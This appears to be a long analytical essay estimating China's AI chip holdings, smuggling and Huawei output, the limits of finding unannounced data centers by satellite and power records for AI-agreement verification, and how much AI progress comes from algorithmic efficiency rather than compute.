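The choice of unit also matters for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's peak performance, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its fast memory, so the legal imports may be more useful than their H100e total suggests.

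The overall range is probably too wide for a 90% interval, because its ends are the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits. If the errors are independent, the four estimates are very unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. The smuggling range has the same flaw, since it adds the limits for 2024 and 2025.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backward from the computing China's AI models need for training and serving users. He too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but with uncertainties this large, such a close match must be partly luck.

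Other figures give rougher support. Without the chips abroad, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, which is close to the customs-based share of about 10%. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

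The Institute for Progress's figure for remote access is nearly identical but makes up only 22% of the institute's total for China in 2026. That implies a total of about 4.5 million, near the top of ChinaTalk's range. New chips delivered in 2026 could explain part of the difference.

Chips that Chinese companies use abroad also count toward other totals. ChinaTalk's largest single item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. An analyst could reasonably credit its capacity to Oracle as the owner, to Malaysia as the location or to China as the user's home country, but adding all three would count the same capacity three times.

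### Huawei's output and its stockpiles

Huawei doesn't publish its sales of Ascend chips, so outsiders mostly rely on analysts' estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would explain its lower number.

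The distinction matters because Huawei had built up stocks of foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei could therefore produce far more chips in 2025 than Chinese factories could have supplied alone.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its memory supply, since HBM is the main bottleneck:

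| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Together they would provide 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Nvidia is expected to ship.

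*The Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. This supports Epoch AI's total less than an independent estimate would, because half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

Smuggled memory can also be counted twice. Once Huawei puts it into an Ascend chip, the domestic total already includes its contribution, so it shouldn't be counted again as smuggled computing power.

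### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100e, because smugglers had little reason to smuggle weaker models and Nvidia's Blackwell chips only began shipping in volume at the very end of the year.

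For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to the one CNAS had used. It gave each uncertain quantity a range of possible values based on press reports and other evidence. The program then drew values at random from these ranges 200,000 times and calculated the total each time. The median total was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

One input to the simulation was a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in a single quarter, and that the B200 was the most popular. At $40,000 per chip, $1 billion buys 25,000 B200s, or about 62,500 H100e, which would add up to 250,000 H100e over a year. If smugglers charged 50% more than the normal price, the same money would buy only about 167,000 H100e a year. The simulation's result is higher than both figures, which is possible because the *Financial Times* gave a minimum.

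A single criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of 240,000 H100e by 30%. In that case, executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators have discovered, so they are most useful for setting a minimum.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sale to whoever first bought them. An analyst who adds them to China's share therefore has to subtract them from another owner's. Epoch AI began including smuggled Nvidia chips in its ownership estimates on April 30, 2026, according to its changelog, but the database description still lists them as excluded. The description is probably out of date, and comparisons of China's share before and after April need to allow for the change.

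### Orders are not deliveries

ChinaTalk left out Chinese orders for two more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be stuck in "regulatory limbo". Epoch AI wrote that the H200 would go on sale in China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak performance as an H100, so deliveries of 460,000 would match all the computing power China had legally imported since 2020. Counting the orders before delivery risks including computing power that never arrives.

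Tender documents, in which a buyer invites suppliers to bid, can reveal the chip model, the quantity and sometimes the location long before a building is finished. They also require care, because they describe what the buyer wants, which may differ from what it receives. ChinaTalk used tender documents to estimate some of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Supply estimates can show whether a plan is realistic. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so DeepSeek would need half of the year's output. DeepSeek may well get them eventually, but an analyst who added all 160,000 to China's total when the plan was reported would have counted mostly chips that Huawei had not yet made.

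## Searching for data centers nobody has announced

Some of the AI computing capacity missing from Epoch AI's database could be in sites whose owners have never announced them. An observer looking for such a site has no news report to start from and may have to search a whole country.

A national search for unannounced data centers has to rule out millions of buildings. Epoch AI had a much smaller task when it looked for Amazon's data center in Mississippi, because it already knew the owner and the county and only had to rule out the other large buildings in that county.

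Searching for unannounced data centers requires far more imagery than monitoring known sites. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, so a single set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost at least $144 million. Free Sentinel-2 images cover the whole country, but a building of 2,000 square meters takes up only 20 pixels in them. An analyst could use the free images to rule out empty land and buy sharper images of the rest.

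### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a country has 5 million commercial and industrial buildings, and 50 of them are unannounced AI data centers. A program looks at an image of every building and flags the ones that resemble data centers. Assume that it finds all 50. Its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary buildings that it flags by mistake, so

share of flagged buildings that are real = 50 / (50 + 5,000,000 × false-positive rate)

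The last column of the table assumes that an analyst spends ten minutes checking each flagged building.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged buildings that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.1% | 8,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1% | 840 hours |
| 0.01% | 500 | 9% | 92 hours |
| 0.001% | 50 | 50% | 17 hours |

A program that correctly rules out 99% of ordinary buildings would still raise enough false alarms in this search to occupy one analyst full-time for about four years. In a county with 100 large buildings, the same program would raise about one false alarm.

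Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run the program on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm.

A second check with a false-positive rate of 1% would reduce the program's 50,000 false alarms to 500 if the two made mistakes independently. But their mistakes are often related. A hospital, for example, has large cooling units, backup generators and a steady demand for electricity, so it could resemble a data center in all three ways.

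### A classifier and its four misses

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that uses satellite images to classify buildings as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. At least one of the four was a small university cluster.

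Four facilities are too few to show where detection stops working. Even a program that detected half of all such small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger facilities the program found. If there were 20, finding them all would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%. They also don't give a false-positive rate, so the rates in the table above are assumptions. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit is based on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

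The result for large facilities is consistent with Epoch AI missing many sites under 100 MW, because recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding the right image. The facilities in Clymer's sample were already on someone's list, but according to 404 Media, Epoch AI expects some sites to be so obscure that no news reports, rumors or existing databases mention them.

### What changes as a site gets smaller

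Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection at four sizes, assuming about 1 kW per H100e. They describe the equipment in detail only from 10,000 H100e up, so the first row of the table is an estimate based on the capacities given earlier, roughly 1.7 MW per air-cooled chiller and 30 MW per large cooling tower.

| H100e | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
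|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About 60 air-cooled chillers or four large cooling towers | Few, mainly heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Some very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Almost any building with packaged air conditioning |

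A data center with 10,000 H100e can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of big cooling towers next to such a small building is therefore unusual.

Even if only 3% of the 5 million buildings in the earlier example had a cooling tower, that would still be 150,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that ordinary buildings usually have small towers on the roof, while a data center of this size has tall ones on the ground. An analyst or program would have to tell the two apart very reliably.

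The argument also depends on the type of cooling. Many AI data centers, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers, and a 10 MW site would need only about six chillers of the size used at Colossus 2. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, so a search based on cooling equipment could miss sites well above the supposed limit.

Data centers below 10,000 H100e often lack the main clue, large cooling equipment, because large cooling towers and water-cooled plants are only economical above about 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data center normally uses the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and about 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers. At 100 H100e, the whole data center fits into a 12-meter container, and its condensers look like those of the packaged air conditioners on 43% of commercial buildings. Better images don't solve this problem, because even aerial photographs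 with details only centimeters wide show just the outside of the building.

Electricity records have a similar limitation. A data center tends to draw a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size that it was for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. The range is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

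Other industries add to the number of candidate sites. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. At 100 kW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide by the same 2023 estimate, and millions of American businesses that use a comparable amount of power.

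A search for steady loads could also miss AI sites where demand follows the working day. Fast power swings during a training run matter less, because they wouldn't show up in hourly records.

Observers see equipment sized to a site's power, so the detection limit in H100e depends on how much computing capacity the chips provide per megawatt. At Horinger's ratio, 10 MW supports only about 4,800 H100e. The same power supports about 12,000 at Colossus 2 and about 20,000 at Google's newest building in Council Bluffs. Epoch AI's projection for a Google building in 2028 implies about 51,000. If 10 MW remains the smallest site that satellites can reliably identify, the computing capacity that fits below that limit will keep growing as chips improve.

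All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Concealment weakens every detection method, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Can untraced chips set an upper limit?

Chip sales offer another way to estimate how much could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total, 4.5 million have not been traced to an owner. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of those, though this figure is their judgment rather than a calculation. They treat it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

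The biggest problem with this reasoning is that a company could buy chips openly and install them in a building that no outsider has identified. Those chips would count as traced because their owner is known, so the million isn't an upper limit on computing power at unknown sites.

The untraced remainder is also sensitive to small errors. If the true world total were 5% higher, another million H100e would be untraced, doubling the supposed limit. Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips was an error of this size, and it inflated the category where an analyst would look for hidden capacity.

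Chips without a public owner may also belong to an ordinary buyer or to the observer's own government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for American spy agencies. At $40,000 per B200, $9 billion would buy 225,000 chips (about 560,000 H100e), or fewer if the money also covered servers and buildings. The purchase is too recent to be included in the 20.2 million, but two purchases of that size would be enough to account for a million untraced H100e.

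The power requirement gives a more useful limit for a single site. At 1 kW per H100e, a million H100e at one site would draw about 1 GW, as much as the largest data centers in the world, and satellites would very probably reveal it. The sales figures are more useful for estimating the maximum total across many small sites, but they need regular updates. A million H100e is about 5% of 20.2 million. If 5% of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 also went untraced, the limit would more than double within a year.

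*AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As part of this work, the group made a more detailed estimate of how much computing power China could divert to a secret project if it started a year before the agreement.

Their estimate was between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence, according to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that both governments act competently and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of the 20.2 million H100e, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's million.

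The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e. That figure fits the percentages only if the world has more than 100 million H100e by the time of the agreement, about five times as many as at the end of 2025. One author replied that the 1.5 million doesn't yet account for the chance of detection.

The percentages are more useful than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for thinking about a deliberate diversion, because they don't depend on the assumption that every chip with a known owner is in a known place. But they are still based mostly on judgment. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

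### What verification studies expect

Researchers who study how countries could check compliance with an AI agreement generally want to use satellites, but few expect satellites to be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Six include satellite surveillance, five include electricity monitoring, and five include whistleblower protection. None examines whether its methods would still work on much smaller sites.

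*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in November 2024, gives the most skeptical assessment of searching for buildings. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. One reason is that few companies make the chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Another is that several data centers may be able to train a model together, so a small site could matter too. The study's example of a small site has 5,000 chips, about half of Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit if the chips are H100s.

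Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about images. They think satellite and aerial images, including infrared, could help identify hidden data centers, especially if inspectors can then visit suspicious sites. They also want information from suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. In the false-alarm example, inspectors could realistically visit 100 buildings but not 50,000, so they would first need other evidence to shorten the list.

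Infrared images would rule out some candidates, such as empty warehouses, but heat alone doesn't identify an AI data center because other industrial sites are hot too. SatVu plans to use its thermal images to monitor blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu also says that a group of satellites it hasn't yet launched could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. If they can, the repeated images might help distinguish steady operation from occasional activity.

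Electricity records could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a good complement to satellite images. But utilities would have to share the records. A government can probably arrange this in its own country, but a rival country has little reason to allow it.

Several of the proposals would require finding sites far below the detection limit. The table converts the proposals' limits on processing speed into H100e, using the H100's peak 8-bit performance. At 16-bit precision, the figures would be twice as high.

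| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Prohibition starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 16 H100s | No speed limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | About 50 H100e | About 5,000 H100e |
| Aguirre (2025) | About 500 H100e | About 50,000 H100e |

Only Aguirre's prohibition applies to sites clearly large enough for satellites to identify. For the others, an agreement would have to rely mainly on chip tracking, declarations and inspections. The gap may widen because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

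### What government agencies can add

Intelligence agencies have sources that outside researchers lack. They can intercept communications, recruit people inside companies or ministries, and combine what they learn with classified images. A tip from one well-placed employee could narrow a search from millions of buildings to one town.

*Espionage in Our AI Future*, a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but will also flood the world with disinformation. The argument is about espionage in general, but it applies well to the search for unannounced data centers, since a person who has worked in a building can explain what its chillers are for.

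Technical methods may add less. Intercepting a data center's internet traffic wouldn't necessarily reveal a training run, because most of the distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to check a suspected site rather than search a whole country.

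How well intelligence agencies combine different sources is mostly guesswork. In 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended that US agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's cooperation, a task it compares to tracking nuclear material. It wants the agencies to combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and information about the chip supply chain. It also wants analysts who cover Chinese technology to have access to all raw intelligence on the subject.

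These recommendations suggest the work is incomplete, but the institute is an outside think tank and may not know what the agencies already do. It isn't publicly known how small a data center the agencies can find, how often they mistake other buildings for one, or whether they have ever searched an entire country. An agency could be able to detect data centers much smaller than 10 MW, but the public evidence doesn't show that any of them can.

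## How much AI progress the compute figures capture

Even a complete list of the world's AI data centers, hidden ones included, would only show how much computing power developers have. How good their models are also depends on their methods, which have improved quickly. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

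Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 5 × 10^25 FLOP the next. If its new methods need a third as much computation to reach the same performance, its effective compute has grown 15-fold (5 × 3). With the old methods, it would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train an equally good model.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also reduce the computation a model needs, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The definition also works badly for distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and distillation alone doesn't produce a model better than the original.

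### How researchers estimate efficiency gains

Researchers need each model's performance, training compute and release date to estimate efficiency gains. Developers often keep training compute secret, so many of the compute figures are themselves estimates.

One way to estimate how fast training efficiency improves is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure the slope of a line drawn through them. Only a few models fall on each line, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would be a 5^12-fold, or 244 million-fold, improvement in efficiency.

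The alternative is a statistical model of how compute and methods produce performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same methods, so only compute should make a difference. The average value of k was 0.168.

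Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its training compute by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The uncertainty is large because k comes from only three model families with four models each. One family gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

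An older estimate of about 3× per year is still widely used. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. The study covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower.

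By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports very fast progress. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, drew trend lines through models released between 2023 and 2025. The median line gives 16× per year, while an average with subjective weights gives 60×. The post forecasts 20× for the following year.

The newest estimate is much lower, at about 2.5× per year (0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached it by pooling four earlier results, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models that achieve a fixed score on a science test.

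| Source | Rate per year | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Mostly the compute needed to run a model |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Training compute of the most capable models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | The author's best guess for all training |
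| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (for the forecast of 20×) | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put algorithmic progress at about 4× per year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He can see his company's methods, which outside researchers can't, but his figure is a guess.

### The share that outsiders can see

Physical compute and efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add up. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of g, the share of effective-compute growth that comes from physical compute is

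visible share = ln c / (ln c + ln g)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts c at about 5 for the models that use the most training compute. With g = 3, the share is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%.

Satellite images show data centers but not training runs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3× per year. Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled only every ten months, or about 2.3× per year, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Someone who can estimate only a site's megawatts therefore sees a smaller share of AI progress.

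| Efficiency gain per year | Training compute (5× per year) | Capacity of the largest site (doubles every 7 months) | Power of the largest site (doubles every 10 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 59% | 52% | 43% |
| 6× | 47% | 40% | 32% |
| 10× | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| 16× | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| 60× | 28% | 22% | 17% |

For the middle estimates of 6× and 10×, growth in training compute accounts for somewhat less than half of the growth in effective compute, and growth in the largest site's power accounts for about 30%.

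Tadepalli makes a similar calculation for the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31–71%), which leaves 54% for compute. This is close to the figures in the first two rows of the table.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes much more of the progress to compute. It finds that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for about 81% of the combined gain.

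That figure leaves out the methods that developers keep to themselves. According to the study, one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

These percentages are an accounting breakdown of progress and don't measure cause and effect. A visible share of 47% doesn't mean that AI would have improved 47% as fast if nobody had found better methods. Developers find better methods partly by running experiments on their chips, and better methods make chips more worth buying. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, efficiency would probably have improved more slowly too, but the formula can't be used to estimate how much more slowly.

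### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from statistical noise, but the studies also measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Followers can copy published ideas, distill existing models and focus on goals they know are possible. Developers at the frontier have fewer shortcuts. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* likewise finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier.

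The last row of the table therefore combines growth in the leaders' compute with the followers' efficiency gains. A share of 28% is probably too low for progress at the frontier.

The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon a capability could fit into a data center too small for satellites to identify. Suppose training a certain model takes a cluster of 100,000 H100e today. If the chips stayed the same, a cluster of 10,000 H100e could do the job just as quickly after about 25 months at 3× per year, 15 months at 6× or 7 months at 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the same range of 3× to 60× and warns that limits on training compute would have to keep falling. They would become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could ever train a dangerous model.

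The choice of test also affects how much progress is credited to algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

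Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train models specifically to do well on them. One reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 16–26× per year was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but an overestimate of algorithmic progress itself.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run of its V3 model. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If it also draws the same power, the run needed about

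2,048 × 1,218 W ≈ 2.5 MW of IT power

At a peak PUE of 1.4, this comes to 3.5 MW of facility power. Colossus 2 had more than 500 times as much computing capacity in June 2026. The V3 cluster is also well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable, so outsiders might never have found it if DeepSeek hadn't described it.

DeepSeek's published cost covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. The 2,048 chips therefore show how little hardware a developer needs once it knows how to train such a model, but not how much DeepSeek used in the research that led to it.

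OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of its GPT models as for the one before. But GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It was still better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

A change in post-training explains this. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques would cut the pre-training cost to $20 million, and the total from $202 million to $22 million.

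Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 wasn't the only example. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Training compute for these models therefore grew by at most 1.55× per year, compared with 5× for the models with the most compute, which weren't always the best. With c = 1.55 and g = 6, the visible share would be only 20%.

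The saving may be temporary, however. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million spent on post-training in the example would grow to $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pre-training cost. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's total compute use grew even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Its spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Estimates based on data centers would have correctly shown the growth in total capacity, but not the smaller final run.

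### Gains that appear only at large scale

The visible-share calculation assumes that the gains from better methods don't depend on compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that many of these gains depend on how much compute a developer uses.

They first tested individual improvements on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They changed one part at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same result. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together improved it less than tenfold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7× improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9×.

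Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The total was therefore under 100×, while the 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues treated the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a fixed number. A new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If f(C) is always 3, the new method needs a third of the compute at any scale. But if f(C) rises with C, the new method helps large developers more than small ones.

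The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was of the second kind. Epoch AI cites a comparison from the study in which a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, every fivefold increase in compute would roughly double it. A developer that used five times as much compute each year would then seem to improve its algorithms by about 2× per year, even with no new algorithmic ideas.

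Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the larger models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360×. They attribute 352× to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers and 3.7× to a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes only about 2.6×. (Tadepalli quotes a higher total for the same study, 6,930×, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is again about 2.6×.)

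A 2.6× gain over 11 years is about 9% per year. If that were the only progress independent of compute, the data center figures would capture about 95% of AI progress instead of 59%, because most of what looked like algorithmic progress would depend on building more data centers.

That conclusion relies on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the largest models in the calculation used about 10^23, a million times as much. The study also included no experiments of its own on better data and no measurements of gains from post-training, which were decisive for GPT-5.

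Scale also can't easily explain why models kept improving in 2025, when the training compute of the best ones grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely reason, and makes a similar argument about the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At 10× per year, efficiency would have improved almost a million-fold, which seems too much to come from the differences between the two models' designs. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for training models by trial and error. Satellite images don't show this spending unless it leads to more computing.

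Some of the measured efficiency gains came from building larger clusters, while others came from better data or training methods that work on the same chips. The visible share is therefore probably higher than the simple formula suggests, but well below 95%.

### Computing power for experiments

Developers also need computing power to find better methods in the first place, through experiments that come before the final training run.

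Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on cloud computing in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives a total of $5 billion for research and development.

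Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments and other research, and was about two thirds of everything OpenAI spent on computing that year.

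The investor documents date from September 2024, so some of the year's figures were still projections. If the research cost was spread over four years instead of two, the final runs' share would be smaller still, about 7%. These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of computation, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors.

The pattern isn't unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu used stock market filings to make the same comparison for two much smaller Chinese developers:

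| Developer | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its experiments and other research would have cost roughly three to nine times as much as V3's final run. DeepSeek wouldn't necessarily have needed a larger data center for this work, since it could have run the experiments on the same chips over a longer period.

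Some experiments at the frontier have to be large. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a company that ran only small experiments might have abandoned the idea.

Developing AI requires experiments as well as final training runs, so data centers are a better guide to future progress than the size of the final runs would suggest. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Even if its final runs stayed the same size, OpenAI could use the extra computing to test many more ideas.

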